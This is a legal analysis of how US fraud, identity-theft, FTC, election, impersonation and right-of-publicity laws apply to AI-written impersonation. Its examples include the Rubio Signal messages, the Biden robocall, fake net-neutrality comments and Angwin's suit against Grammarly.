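Two years after *Ciminelli*, the Court refused to narrow the statute further. Stamatios Kousisis managed projects for a painting company that won contracts to work on a Philadelphia bridge and railway station. He had promised to buy supplies from a disadvantaged business, but that business only passed invoices along for a fee. The painting was fine, and Kousisis argued that Pennsylvania had lost nothing because it got what it paid for. Several appeals courts would have agreed with him, but all nine justices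 voted to uphold his conviction. Barrett reasoned that a person who gets money through a material lie has obtained it by fraud even if he gives something of equal value in return.

This matters for AI text because the text may be good enough to satisfy the buyer. Suppose a stranger emails a magazine as Joan Petrie, offers it a column, has a model write one in her style and collects $800. The magazine's readers enjoy the column. Before 2025, the appeals court in New York was one of those that required an intent to cause financial loss, so he could have argued there that he never meant to cause the magazine a loss, but that defence is no longer available.

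The stranger could still argue that his lie was not material. Barrett left the exact test for materiality open, because Kousisis had not contested the point. The government itself proposed a stricter test, under which a lie must go to "the very essence" of the bargain, and Thomas doubted that Kousisis's lie would have met it. The magazine thought it was buying a column by Petrie, so the stranger's lie would probably be material under either test.

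The outcome is harder to predict for the freelancer who falsely certifies that she wrote an article without AI. Whether or not the certificate counts as forgery, the lie might well be wire fraud, since she told it to get paid. If the editor had asked for the certificate, the lie would be material under the traditional test. Under the stricter test, a court would have to decide whether the editor was buying a good article or an article by a human.

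### Fakes that are after something else

The fake confession of plagiarism is almost certainly not wire fraud. Its sender wants to damage Petrie's reputation, and the Supreme Court repeated in *Kousisis* that the statute does not cover schemes aimed at intangible interests unconnected to property.

A prosecutor might point out that the newspaper would have to spend money investigating. The Golb emails led New York University to open an inquiry, which took up its staff's time. But the Court rejected a similar argument in *Kelly v. United States* (2020), about New Jersey officials who closed traffic lanes to punish a local mayor. The justices held that the public employees' time the scheme took up was only an "incidental byproduct", and that a fraudster must be aiming at money or property.

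The sender might instead want the paper to drop Petrie's column, which would cost her income. Wire fraud is a poor fit here, because the sender would not obtain any of the money she lost. The case is stronger if he is a rival columnist who hopes to take over her slot and salary, because he would then be lying to the newspaper to get its money. The argument would be about whether he did it mainly for the pay or out of spite.

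Political fakes that don't seek money or property fall outside wire fraud law for the same reason. Someone could use a model to write an email in a mayoral candidate's name, telling her supporters that she has withdrawn. The sender wants to change the election result, and wire fraud law has not protected the right to an honest election since 1987. He would commit wire fraud if he instead asked her supporters for donations in her name and kept the money, but the most damaging political fakes are unlikely to ask for money.

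### Federal identity theft

Section 1028(a)(7) of the U.S. criminal code, part of *Fraud and related activity in connection with identification documents*, makes it a crime to knowingly use, without lawful authority, another person's "means of identification" to commit a violation of federal law or a state felony, or in connection with one. The maximum sentence is 15 years if the offender obtains at least $1,000 in a year, and usually five otherwise.

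The government has to prove that the defendant had criminal intent, but not that the defendant's act led to another crime, according to *Fraud in Connection with Identification Documents*, the Ninth Circuit's model instruction for juries in the western states.

For the finance-chief email, this gives prosecutors another charge. For the fake confession, it could be the only federal charge, because the other crime need not involve money. Whether prosecutors can bring it depends on state law. New York's misdemeanors of basic forgery and criminal impersonation don't qualify as the other crime, so a prosecutor there would have to prove felony forgery. The Texas felony of online impersonation does qualify, so someone who posted the confession on a website in Texas could face a federal charge that someone who emailed it in New York might escape.

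Section 1028 may also cover some political fakes. A candidate who violates the Federal Election Campaign Act by fraudulently sending an email in an opponent's name would, on the section's wording, be using a means of identification in connection with a violation of federal law. The wire fraud statute would not cover that email unless it asked for money.

Section 1028A, the aggravated identity theft statute, adds two years in prison when someone uses another person's identity during certain felonies, including wire fraud. The text on govinfo rules out probation and generally requires the two years to be served after any other sentence.

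Prosecutors had come to use this section for conduct that few people would call identity theft. David Dubin helped run a psychological testing company that overcharged Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, by exaggerating an employee's qualifications. The claim was for $338, but because it included the patient's Medicaid number, prosecutors added a charge of aggravated identity theft. Justice Sonia Sotomayor rejected this reading in the Supreme Court's *Dubin v. United States* (2023), noting that it would make a waiter an identity thief for serving flank steak and charging the customer's card for filet mignon.

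The Court held that the misuse of someone's identity must be "at the crux" of what makes the conduct criminal. In a fraud case, this roughly depends on whether the defendant lied about who was involved or only about how or when something was done. A pharmacist who opens a bank account in a patient's name has lied about who is opening it, but an ambulance company that bills for extra miles has lied only about how the service was provided, even though the patient's name is on the bill.

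The fake finance chief is a clear case of aggravated identity theft under this test, because the fraud consists entirely of lying about who sent the email. If a real supplier overcharged the newspaper and listed the finance chief as the contact on the invoice, the supplier could be guilty of wire fraud but not of aggravated identity theft. *Dubin* therefore mostly protects people who name a real person while lying about something else, and does little for people who send falsely signed text.

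### Whether a writing style is a means of identification

The statutory definition covers "any name or number" that can identify a specific individual, alone or together with other information, and lists names as its first example. The finance chief's name qualifies even if hundreds of people share it, because the clerk also knows where he works. His email address would probably qualify too, as a unique electronic address. If the fraudster uses an address one letter away from his, that address is the fraudster's own, so the name is what matters.

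A fraudster who invents an employee still commits wire fraud, but the section doesn't apply, because it covers only the means of identification of "another person".

The list of examples also includes fingerprints, voice prints and any "other unique physical representation", so prosecutors can argue that a cloned voice identifies a person even when no name is used. The list has no similar entry for prose. The Ninth Circuit has held that a signature also counts, but a signature, unlike Petrie's dry manner, is a way of writing a name.

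There is a reasonable argument that the definition includes style. Software that recognises authors often turns their prose into numbers, such as how frequently they use certain words, and experiments by Desai and colleagues showed that some writers can be identified this way. A set of numbers that picks out one writer is arguably a "number that may be used" to identify her. The Ninth Circuit reads the definition broadly and has held that the intended purpose of a name or number doesn't matter.

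Still, the argument probably fails. The publisher of the unsigned rent-control essay used sentences that resemble Petrie's, not a number, even if someone else could calculate one from the essay afterwards. The example closest to style, "physical representation", refers to the body. In *Dubin* the Supreme Court also warned against reading surprising breadth into unclear criminal statutes, and it would be surprising if Congress had made writing like someone a possible federal offence. The publisher has another defence too, because his imitation isn't connected with any obvious federal violation or state felony.

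### The FTC's impersonation rule

The FTC enforces section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce and already covers most impersonation scams. A more specific FTC rule (Federal Register, 2024) took effect on April 1, 2024. It prohibits materially and falsely posing as a government body or business, or as one of its officers, and misrepresenting an affiliation with one.

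The Federal Trade Commission adopted the rule to make it easier to recover money for victims. In 2021 the Supreme Court decided in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the Commission could not use its usual route to federal court to get refunds. Without a rule, it had to win an administrative case, survive any appeal, and then file a second lawsuit and prove that the defendant had been dishonest. When a scammer breaks a rule, the Commission can go straight to court for refunds and can also ask for civil penalties. According to Newsroom America, by October 2026 it had won more than $80 million for consumers since the rule took effect.

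The rule fits the finance-chief email well. An "officer" includes executives, employees and agents, and the Commission's examples include sending messages while posing as a business's officer, faking a business's email address, and using a lookalike web address such as "rnicrosoft.com", where "rn" passes for "m". The rule does not depend on how the sender composed the message.

The rule's definition of an officer also lets it protect more individuals than its title suggests. Petrie is on the newspaper's staff, so someone who writes to payroll as Petrie is posing as an employee of a business. If she were a freelancer with no employer, the same email would probably fall outside the rule. The Commission would probably not sue over one payroll email in either case, since it tends to pursue operations with many victims.

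The rule is easier to enforce than any of the criminal laws because it doesn't require an intent to deceive. To get civil penalties, however, the Commission must show that the defendant knew the conduct was unfair or deceptive and prohibited by a rule, or that the circumstances made this obvious.

Some commenters thought the draft rule was too broad. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation complained that, read literally, it would penalise anyone who went to a Halloween party as a Microsoft executive. The Commission responded by limiting the rule to material deception in commerce, and explained that it does not cover impersonation in political or other non-commercial speech. Like wire fraud law, the rule therefore does not cover the fake confession or the email announcing a candidate's withdrawal.

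### The 2024 proposal and where it stands

On the day it published the rule, the Commission proposed to extend it to cover impersonation of individuals. The proposal, in the Federal Register's *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024), was mainly a response to romance scams and to calls from strangers pretending to be a grandchild in trouble. From 2019 to 2023, consumers reported 307,370 romance scams, with losses of about $4.98 billion. They also reported 152,696 cases of people posing as friends or relatives, with losses of about $339 million. The Commission thought the real losses were probably much higher, because many victims never report them.

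The new prohibition would cover posing as any person, "real or fictitious", so it would protect the freelance version of Petrie. Its examples include using an email address that contains an individual's name and contacting someone while identifying an individual "by implication". The second might cover a sender who never gives Petrie's name but writes in her manner and mentions her column. This would be wider than identity theft law, though the deception would still have to be commercial and material. The Commission said it was not making anything newly illegal, since section 5 already prohibited deceptive impersonation of individuals. The amendment would let the Commission seek penalties for a first offence and get refunds faster.

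The second change would make suppliers of goods or services liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that somebody would use what they supplied for unlawful impersonation. In its press release, the FTC asked whether this should apply to companies such as "an AI platform that creates images, video, or text". The FTC included text on the same terms as cloned faces, which is unusual for a measure that its sponsors presented as an answer to deepfakes.

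An earlier draft did not require knowledge, and trade associations objected that it would punish companies whose services criminals happened to use. Adding "reason to know" satisfied some of them, but the cable industry's association, NCTA, wanted liability to require both actual knowledge and a product that was deceptive in itself. State attorneys general instead favoured liability for companies that gave substantial help and should have known about the fraud.

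Whether the proposed rule would cover an AI company depends on how much the company has to know about misuse. Someone who sells a service for writing emails as other companies' executives has every reason to know what customers will do with it. The developer of a general-purpose model knows that some of its millions of users will impersonate people, but not which ones. If that general knowledge were enough, the rule would apply to every AI company and every email provider. If the developer had to know about a particular user, the rule would mostly matter after someone had complained. The proposal's wording allows either reading. The Commission said it was only writing down a principle from existing case law, under which a company that supplies the means of deception is itself liable. Other ways of holding developers responsible do not depend on this rule.

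As far as the FTC's public notices show, the proposal had not become law by late 2026. The FTC announced an informal hearing on it in December 2024 (*Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses*, 2024). Adopting the amendment would have added individuals to the rule's title, but the FTC (2026) was still using the original title in September 2026. It was then asking the public about a different change, to address the role of online platforms in promoting scams.

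The FTC is considering new requirements for platforms whose advertising systems help impersonation scams reach consumers (McDermott, *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Rule to Crack Down on Platform Facilitation*, 2026). MediaPost's *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads* (2026) quotes the agency's complaint that search engines and social media companies profit from ads "regardless of whether the third parties are legitimate". Such a rule could cover fake advertisements, but it would not cover a scam email sent to an accounts clerk.

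It is also at the earliest stage, and the original rule took more than two years to get from that stage into force. For now, a scammer who uses a model to write to a widow as her grandson violates section 5 and probably commits wire fraud, but the Commission cannot get a civil penalty from him for a first offence under the impersonation rule.

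## Posing as officials, candidates and members of the public

Posing as a federal official is a federal crime in the United States, even if the impostor isn't after money. Candidates for office have weaker protection, because the federal ban on impersonating them applies mainly to their rivals and to people raising money. Members of the public whose names impostors put on comments to government agencies have no special protection and depend on general laws against impersonation and fraud.

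### Impersonating a federal official

The U.S. Code's *Officer or employee of the United States* (2020), usually cited as 18 U.S.C. 912, makes it a crime to pretend to be a federal officer or employee and either act in that role or use it to demand or obtain "any money, paper, document, or thing of value". The maximum sentence is three years. The section covers any medium and does not mention an intent to defraud.

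Acting as a federal official can take very little. The U.S. Department of Justice's *1470. False Personation*, an archived guide for prosecutors, cites a 1932 decision in which the defendants had pretended to be immigration officers simply by asking about passports. The department also maintains that the government need not prove that anyone relied on the lie, although a federal appeals court held otherwise in 1946. Courts have generally read the law as protecting the reputation of the federal service as well as the people impostors cheat.

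Joan Petrie holds no federal office, so section 912 does not apply to the payroll email in her name. But if somebody emails her posing as an official of the federal housing department and demands her notes for a column, that is probably a crime under the section even if she deletes the email, because demanding a document is enough.

Federal prosecutors recently brought impersonation charges over written fakes that had nothing to do with money. *Arrested man allegedly impersonated NSA elite hacking unit, Supreme Court chief justice* (Starks, 2026) reports that an Indiana indictment accuses Joshua Culver of four counts of false impersonation and one of using a judge's forged signature. He allegedly gave a county court clerk a document, purportedly from the "Director of TAO", a hacking unit of the National Security Agency, that ordered officials to dismiss a case against him. He also allegedly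 used the forged signature of Chief Justice John Roberts on a dismissal order in another county. The unit was not called TAO at the time, a mistake that, like the small "p" in the Golb emails, made the fake easier to spot but is no defence. The charges are unproven, and they do not depend on how Culver composed the documents.

### The Rubio messages

In mid-June 2025 someone opened an account on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, under the display name "Marco.Rubio@state.gov", which is not Secretary of State Marco Rubio's real email address. The impostor contacted at least five people outside the State Department, including three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress.

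According to the State Department cable quoted in CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows*, the impostor left voicemails on Signal for at least two people and texted one person an invitation to talk on Signal. The officials who wrote the cable thought the impostor wanted access to information or accounts. They also reported that someone had impersonated other department staff by email.

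The evidence that the impostor imitated Rubio's prose is thin. Hudson and Natanson, in *AI generated voice of Marco Rubio used in alarming impersonation campaign*, cited a senior official and the cable for the claim that the messages used AI software to mimic Rubio's "voice and writing style". The cable does refer to AI-generated text. But the only text message that officials described was an invitation to chat, which would show little of anyone's style, and they refused to discuss what the messages contained. Lee (2025), in *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio*, reported that one official told the Associated Press the hoaxes had failed and were "not very sophisticated".

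In a similar case a few weeks earlier, someone posing as Susie Wiles, President Trump's chief of staff, had messaged politicians and business executives. According to AlterNet's *Trump's top aide had her phone hacked*, which summarised a Wall Street Journal report, several recipients found the language stiff, ungrammatical and unlike hers. They also grew suspicious because the impostor asked questions about Trump that Wiles could have answered herself, and requested a cash transfer. A language model would have fixed the grammar but couldn't have given the impostor Wiles's knowledge.

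Section 912 fits the Rubio messages well. Rubio is a federal officer, and inviting a foreign minister to a private conversation is part of a Secretary of State's job, so even the one text message probably counts as acting in the role. If the impostor then asked for information or a login code, prosecutors could also charge a demand for a thing of value, although a defendant might dispute whether either qualifies. The Justice Department reads the statute to apply even though the messages fooled no one.

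Even so, by early December 2026 there were no reports that prosecutors had charged anyone over the messages. The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025), a public warning from that December, traces such impersonation back to 2023. The impostor usually starts with a text message, quickly moves the conversation to an encrypted app, and may then ask for an authentication code, a copy of a passport or a wire transfer. The FBI did not name any suspects.

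Prosecutors use the section, but not often. TRAC, which compiles federal enforcement data, counted 21 prosecutions under it in fiscal year 2026, up to June. In one Brooklyn case, prosecutors charged five people with wire fraud and impersonating federal officers. The defendants allegedly ran a fictitious law firm that found clients on Facebook and held sham immigration hearings for them, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York's *Five Defendants Charged with Impersonating Immigration Judges, Law Enforcement Officers, and Lawyers*. People who stage hearings for paying clients leave much more evidence of who they are than a stranger with a Signal account does. The law was adequate for the Rubio messages, but the authorities apparently couldn't find anyone to charge.

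### Impersonating a candidate under federal law

Section 912 does not help a candidate who holds no federal office. The main federal protection for candidates is the Federal Election Campaign Act's ban on fraudulent misrepresentation, 52 U.S.C. 30124, which expressly covers writing.

Public Citizen petitioned the Federal Election Commission (FEC) for a rule on AI in July 2023, and more than 2,000 comments followed. On September 19, 2024, the FEC voted against starting a rulemaking. Torchinsky's *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI* gives the vote as five to one. The FEC reasoned that the statute was already "technology neutral" and issued its guidance as an interpretive rule, an official statement of how an agency understands existing law.

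That settled which tools the ban covers but left its scope narrow. The Federal Election Commission's *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024) explains that the general prohibition on speaking or writing for an opponent binds only candidates and their agents. Suppose a fake email in a Senate candidate's name tells her supporters that she has withdrawn. The prohibition applies if her opponent's campaign manager sent it, but not if the sender was a supporter of the opponent acting on his own initiative or a foreign troll with no connection to either campaign. The act also covers only federal elections, so it does not apply to a fake email announcing a mayoral candidate's withdrawal, whoever sends it.

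The act's ban on fake fundraising applies to everyone, and impostors often want money. Markovic (2026) reports in *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data* that the FBI warned in October 2026 of scammers who were cloning candidates' voices and setting up fake political action committees to steal money and voter data.

Even supporters of the FEC's action did not expect much of the ban. Public Citizen acknowledged the law's "limitations and narrow reach" in its comment on the petition. Commissioners Lindenbaum and Broussard called the interpretive rule "a small piece of the puzzle" in their *Statement on Interpretive Rule Regarding 52 U.S.C. § 30124*. Many states, including New York, have passed election deepfake laws that apply to more people, though not always to text.

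### The Biden robocall

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters got a phone call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. It used his catchphrase, "What a bunch of malarkey", and told them to save their votes for November. Steve Kramer, a consultant who had worked for Biden's challenger Dean Phillips, admitted organising the calls. The Phillips campaign denied any involvement. Kramer testified that he paid a magician $150 to make the recording and meant it as a warning about the dangers of AI. Although the case involved audio rather than text, a jury had to consider an existing law on impersonating candidates.

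New Hampshire charged Steven Kramer with 13 felony counts of voter suppression and 13 misdemeanor counts of impersonating a candidate, one of each for every voter named in the indictments. The New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Steven Kramer Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls* (2024) quotes both statutes. Voter suppression means knowingly trying to deter someone from voting on "fraudulent, deceptive, misleading, or spurious grounds or information". Candidate impersonation requires the defendant to place a telephone call and falsely represent himself as a candidate during the call.

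By the time of the trial there were 11 counts of each, as New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025) reported. The jury acquitted him on every count on June 13, 2025. He had faced up to seven years in prison on each felony count.

Kramer's lawyers did not dispute that he was behind the calls. *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (Ramer, 2025) reports that they argued the voter suppression law did not apply because the primary was a meaningless straw poll that the Democratic National Committee had not sanctioned. On impersonation, they argued that the message never gave Biden's name and that he was not a declared candidate. Biden had kept his name off the ballot and won as a write-in. Jurors do not have to give reasons, so nobody can be sure which arguments persuaded them. An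 acquittal also sets no precedent.

An email would need Biden's name or account to pass as his, so the argument about the missing name would rarely come up. The argument that he wasn't a declared candidate would apply equally to an email, but a defendant wouldn't need it because the impersonation law covers only telephone calls.

New Hampshire has a law that suits false letters better. The New Hampshire Revised Statutes' *False Documents, Names or Endorsement* (2022) prohibits signing another person's name to "any letter or other document" without authority in order to influence votes, or falsely claiming that the other person wrote it. The person impersonated does not have to be a candidate. Someone who emailed New Hampshire voters as Joan Petrie to say that she had changed her mind about a candidate would probably violate this law. It would also cover the fake withdrawal email, which is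 outside both wire fraud law and, for most senders, the federal campaign law.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had more success against Kramer than the state did. In its *Forfeiture Order* (2024), the FCC fined him $6 million under the Truth in Caller ID Act, with one commissioner dissenting. He had arranged for the calls to show a Democratic activist's home number. When the FCC proposed the fine, the law firm Cooley (2024) pointed out that the case rested on the false number, not the cloned voice. Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. Kramer told the Associated Press that he would not pay his fine.

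He also lost a civil case. The League of Women Voters and three New Hampshire voters sued him under the Voting Rights Act, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act and two state laws on political messages. He refused to take part, so the judge entered a default judgment against him. It awarded each of the three voters $7,500, according to The Laconia Daily Sun, and permanently barred him from similar robocalls. Because Kramer didn't contest the claims, the judgment is little guide to how they would fare against a defendant who did.

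Several of these laws apply only to telephone communications, so the outcome could have been quite different if Kramer had emailed the same message.

| Law | Result for Kramer | Would it cover the same message as an email? |
|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire voter suppression law | Acquittal on 11 counts | Yes, because it names no medium |
| New Hampshire candidate impersonation law | Acquittal on 11 counts | No, it covers only telephone calls |
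| New Hampshire law on false documents | Not among the charges | Probably, if Biden's name is at the bottom |
| Truth in Caller ID Act | $6 million fine | No, an email has no caller ID |
| Telephone Consumer Protection Act | Civil judgment | No |
| Voting Rights Act | Civil judgment | Only if it intimidates, threatens or coerces voters |

### Comments on net neutrality

Before a federal agency makes or repeals a regulation, it usually has to invite comments from the public. Anyone can file one online under any name. The agency does not know how the named person normally writes, so a fake comment does not have to imitate that person's style.

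The FCC received more than 22 million comments on its 2017 repeal of net neutrality rules, which had stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. New York Attorney General Letitia James investigated and concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press.

Broadband for America, a group whose members included AT&T and Comcast, spent $4.2 million on a campaign for repeal that produced about 8.5 million of the fakes. It hired marketing firms called lead generators, which were supposed to use gift cards and sweepstakes to sign people up. Nearly every one of these firms "simply fabricated consumers' responses", according to passages of James's report quoted by Common Dreams (2021). One comment was in the name of Kenneth Langsam of Nassau, New York, who had died seven years earlier. James's office found no evidence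 that the broadband companies knew about the fabrication.

A college student in California apparently submitted about 7.7 million fake comments in favour of keeping the net neutrality rules, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*. He used software to invent the names, so federal identity theft law doesn't cover the comments, and New York's impersonation offence probably doesn't either.

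James obtained $4.4 million in penalties and forfeited profits through civil settlements with three companies, Fluent, Opt-Intelligence and React2Media, according to Law Street Media's *New York AG Investigation Report Finding 18 Million Fake Comments*. New York's Executive Law lets the Attorney General sue a business over repeated fraud or illegality without proving a crime beyond a reasonable doubt, which is much easier than prosecuting someone for each of several million comments.

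Criminal charges also looked possible. A lead generator that invents responses and bills its client for real ones may have committed wire fraud against the broadband group. A separate federal law, 18 U.S.C. 1001, prohibits knowingly making materially false statements to a federal agency. If a fake comment violates that law, using a real person's name on it could also be federal identity theft. The weak point is materiality. Agencies weigh arguments rather than count votes, so a defendant could argue that one more form letter among 22 million could not have influenced anything, though that would be harder to argue about eight million.

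James's report recommended that advocacy groups get valid consent before filing a comment in someone's name, and that agencies hold those groups and their vendors responsible for what they submit. It also called for technical safeguards against automated bulk filing and stronger laws against unauthorised comments. Only the stronger laws would need a legislature, and they were meant to better deter conduct that New York could already pursue.

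### Comments written with AI

The fake comments of 2017 did not require language models. A model makes it easy to word each comment differently, so an official reading a few hundred of them will not notice that they come from one source.

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in much of Southern California, rejected a plan to phase out gas appliances. The board had received more than 20,000 comments against the plan through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for grassroots campaigns, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation republished by Government Technology. A public affairs consultant with industry ties had hired the company. Most items on the board's agenda attract fewer than ten comments, and the newspaper concluded that the comments "almost certainly" affected the decision, according to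 Canary Media.

When the district's staff contacted a small sample of the supposed authors, at least three said they knew nothing about the message sent to the agency. In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten residents denied writing emails sent in their names opposing clean air rules, according to an opinion article on ArcaMax. North Carolina officials heard the same from constituents whose names were on messages supporting a gas pipeline, which were sent through CiviClick.

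These reports show that some comments were probably unauthorised, but three denials in a small sample can't reliably show how many of the 20,000 messages were sent without permission. The law depends on consent, so if a resident agreed to let the campaign send a message that CiviClick's software had drafted, it is the resident's own comment.

In March 2026 California lawmakers asked the state's Attorney General to investigate, according to the Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). Advocates also wanted the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate. California's online impersonation law, section 528.5, does not fit the case well because it requires a harmful or fraudulent purpose. Whoever organised the comments presumably wanted to defeat a regulation, not to harm the residents whose names appeared. A prosecutor could argue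 that falsely attributing political opinions to people on the public record harms them, but would also have to show that this harm was the purpose.

New York's criminal impersonation offence would fit the facts better, because an intent to obtain a benefit is enough and a firm paid to produce comments has that intent. If someone used a model to write a comment against rent control and sent it to a New York housing agency in Petrie's name, a prosecutor could point to the sender's fee or to what the sender stood to gain from the decision.

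A prosecutor in any state would still have to show who knew that the residents had not agreed. A campaign like the one in Southern California involves a client, a consultant and a software company, and possibly another firm that supplied the names. Each may have assumed that one of the others had asked permission.

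## The right of publicity and the commercial use of a writer's name

A clear label keeps the app that sells "advice from Joan Petrie" outside forgery and criminal impersonation law, but Petrie can probably sue its owner anyway. Many US states recognise a right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their names and likenesses. She would usually have to show that the owner used her name commercially without permission, but not that any customer believed she was involved.

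### The rules in New York and California

In 1902 New York's highest court ruled that Abigail Roberson had no claim against a flour company that had put her portrait on thousands of posters without asking her. The legislature created such a claim the next year, now in sections 50 and 51 of the Civil Rights Law.

Section 50 makes it a misdemeanor to use a living person's "name, portrait, picture, likeness, or voice" for advertising or trade without written consent. Section 51 lets that person sue for damages and a court order to stop the use, if the use took place in New York State. If the defendant knowingly broke the rule, the jury can add exemplary damages as a punishment.

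California recognizes two right-of-publicity claims. Section 3344 of its Civil Code applies to anyone who "knowingly" uses another person's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness in goods, or to advertise or sell goods or services, without prior consent. A successful plaintiff receives at least $750 plus any profits from the use, and the losing side pays the winner's legal fees. According to Schneider's *Grammarly Suit Flags Right Of Publicity As Key AI Issue*, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an amendment in October 2025 concerning court orders to stop such use. Judges developed the other claim case by case, as part of the common law. The plaintiff must prove that the defendant used her identity without consent, gained an advantage from her name or likeness, and injured her.

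| | New York, sections 50 and 51 | California, section 3344 | California common law |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the law protects | Name, portrait, picture, likeness, voice | Name, voice, signature, photograph, likeness | Identity |
| Which uses count | Advertising or trade | Use in goods, or to advertise or sell goods or services | Any use to the defendant's advantage |
| Whether the defendant must have known | Only for exemplary damages | Yes | No |

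None of these claims requires fame, though an unknown person may recover less in damages. Other states have different rules. In an essay quoted in FlowingData's *Why Sue Grammarly* (2026), Julia Angwin, the journalist suing Grammarly's owner, complains that some states protect only celebrities and some prohibit only the use of a name in advertising.

### News, fiction and other exceptions

New York courts hold that an article is not a use for "trade" merely because its publisher makes a profit. Otherwise, a newspaper would need written consent from everyone it named. In *Finger v. Omni* (1990), a magazine illustrated a piece about caffeine and fertility with a photograph of a couple and their six children, who had nothing to do with the research. The family lost because fertility was a newsworthy subject and a picture of a large family had a real connection to it. The newsworthiness exception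 does not cover pictures with no such connection, or advertisements disguised as articles. Novels, plays and films usually fall outside the statute too.

Section 3344 has its own exemption for news, public affairs, sports broadcasts and political campaigns. For other expressive works, California courts apply a transformative-use test, which depends on whether the defendant added enough creative expression to make the result more than a likeness of the plaintiff. An artist who sold T-shirts with a realistic drawing of the Three Stooges failed that test in 2001.

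These exceptions leave Petrie without a publicity claim over many possible uses of her name. A satirist may publish a labelled parody of her column. The trade magazine that invented a quotation from her was reporting on public affairs, so she would need another claim, such as defamation. The fake confession sent to her editor is not advertising or trade. Publicity law fits best when a business puts her name in a product or an advertisement.

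### What Grammarly's tool displayed

Grammarly did that to Julia Angwin with a tool called Expert Review, which her lawyers, Romer-Friedman and Berman (2026), describe in her *Class Action Complaint*. The tool launched in August 2025 for customers paying $12 a month. After a customer uploaded a draft, it displayed a message that it was "finding experts to review your piece", and then "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin", with a short description of her career. Brief comments such as "Sharpen the opening" appeared under her name beside passages of the draft. Clicking on a comment opened a longer suggestion, labeled as "inspired" by her, and a button to insert sample text.

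Some of the sample text was bad advice for a journalist. *Why I'm suing Grammarly* (Angwin, 2026) describes a suggested new opening for a news article about hospital websites that sent private medical data to Facebook. The opening was about a patient named Laura, whom the model had made up. Angwin later said that this kind of deception could end a journalist's career, according to the Authors Guild's *Authors Are Suing Grammarly*.

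Angwin learned about the tool from an article by Casey Newton, another journalist whose name it used. Her complaint, dated 11 March 2026, sues Superhuman, Grammarly's owner, under California's common-law right of publicity, California's section 3344, and New York's sections 50 and 51. It also claims unjust enrichment, which would require the company to give up money it had no fair right to keep. She wants to represent everyone in the United States whose name appeared in Expert Review without consent, with a subclass for New York residents. According to the complaint, the class has hundreds of members or more.

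Superhuman first offered to remove writers who emailed an opt-out address. But it published no list of its experts, as Defector's *Vindicated At Last In My Years-Long Loathing Of Grammarly* pointed out, so writers had to use the tool to see whether they appeared. Kaitlyn Tiffany, a writer at The Atlantic, pasted in many of her own articles, but the tool never offered her as an expert, according to Language Log's *Super Fakehuman grammar everything advice*. The company then disabled the feature. Its chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, promised to give experts "real control" over how it represents them, but he called the lawsuit meritless and said the company would fight it.

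The case is before Judge John G. Koeltl, according to Law360's *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026). By early December 2026 there were no reports of a ruling, a settlement or a decision on whether it can proceed as a class action.

### Whether an old law can do the job

Angwin wrote in the New York Times that she would normally call for new laws for a new technology, but that here "there is an old law that's able to do the job". The facts support her, since Grammarly displayed her name in a paid service without her written consent. New York's statute does not require proof of how the company produced the comments, just as it did not matter how the flour company printed its posters.

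Superhuman will probably argue that it was only crediting a source. The company has said the tool used publicly available information from other companies' language models, according to a Publishers Lunch item reposted on Bubbles, and nobody owns a writing tip. J. W. Brewer, a commenter on Language Log, thought a service could lawfully edit drafts to follow the rules in William Strunk and E. B. White's style manual and mention both men when describing what it does. But Strunk and White did write those rules, while Angwin never advised anyone to open a news story with an invented patient. A credit also doesn't usually appear as an editor's comment in the margin.

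Section 3344 gives the company two better arguments. First, it requires a knowing use, and Superhuman could say that a model picked the experts, so nobody at the company knew Angwin's name would come up. That would be hard to maintain after Newton's article, and a company that designs a tool to name real experts knows it will use somebody's name. Second, for services, unlike goods, the section covers the use of a name only for advertising or selling, and customers saw Angwin's name after they had subscribed. The complaint alleges, however, that the names were central to a feature that helped sell subscriptions. Neither argument would defeat the New York claim, which covers trade generally and requires knowledge only for exemplary damages.

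The company could also claim that the comments are protected expression. In California, it would have to pass the transformative-use test. Schneider thinks New York is stricter and makes a defendant liable for using a name for advertising or trade without written consent. What counts as trade is still arguable, but the exceptions mostly protect works about a person, and comments on a stranger's draft are not about Angwin.

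The biggest risk to the lawsuit may be that a judge refuses to certify a nationwide class, because publicity law varies between states and a Texan's claim might belong under Texas law. Angwin's lawyers try to avoid this by relying on California law for everyone, because the company built and ran the tool from its San Francisco headquarters. They also acknowledge that individual damages might be too small to justify separate lawsuits, so many writers with good claims might not sue if the class fails.

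### Cloned voices, swapped faces and disclaimers

Grammarly stated in a disclaimer that references to experts were "for informational purposes only" and did not indicate affiliation or endorsement. This is little help against a publicity claim, because a disclaimer is not consent. It might even hurt Grammarly, because a company that writes such a disclaimer probably knows that it doesn't have permission, which makes exemplary damages in New York easier to justify.

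A ruling about AI voices supports this reading. Someone working for Lovo, which sells AI voice-overs, hired the New York voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage through the freelance site Fiverr, paying Lehrman $1,200 and Sage $400. The actors were told the recordings were for internal use only. Lehrman later heard a podcast narrated in what sounded like his own voice. Lovo was selling clones of the two actors' voices under the names "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman".

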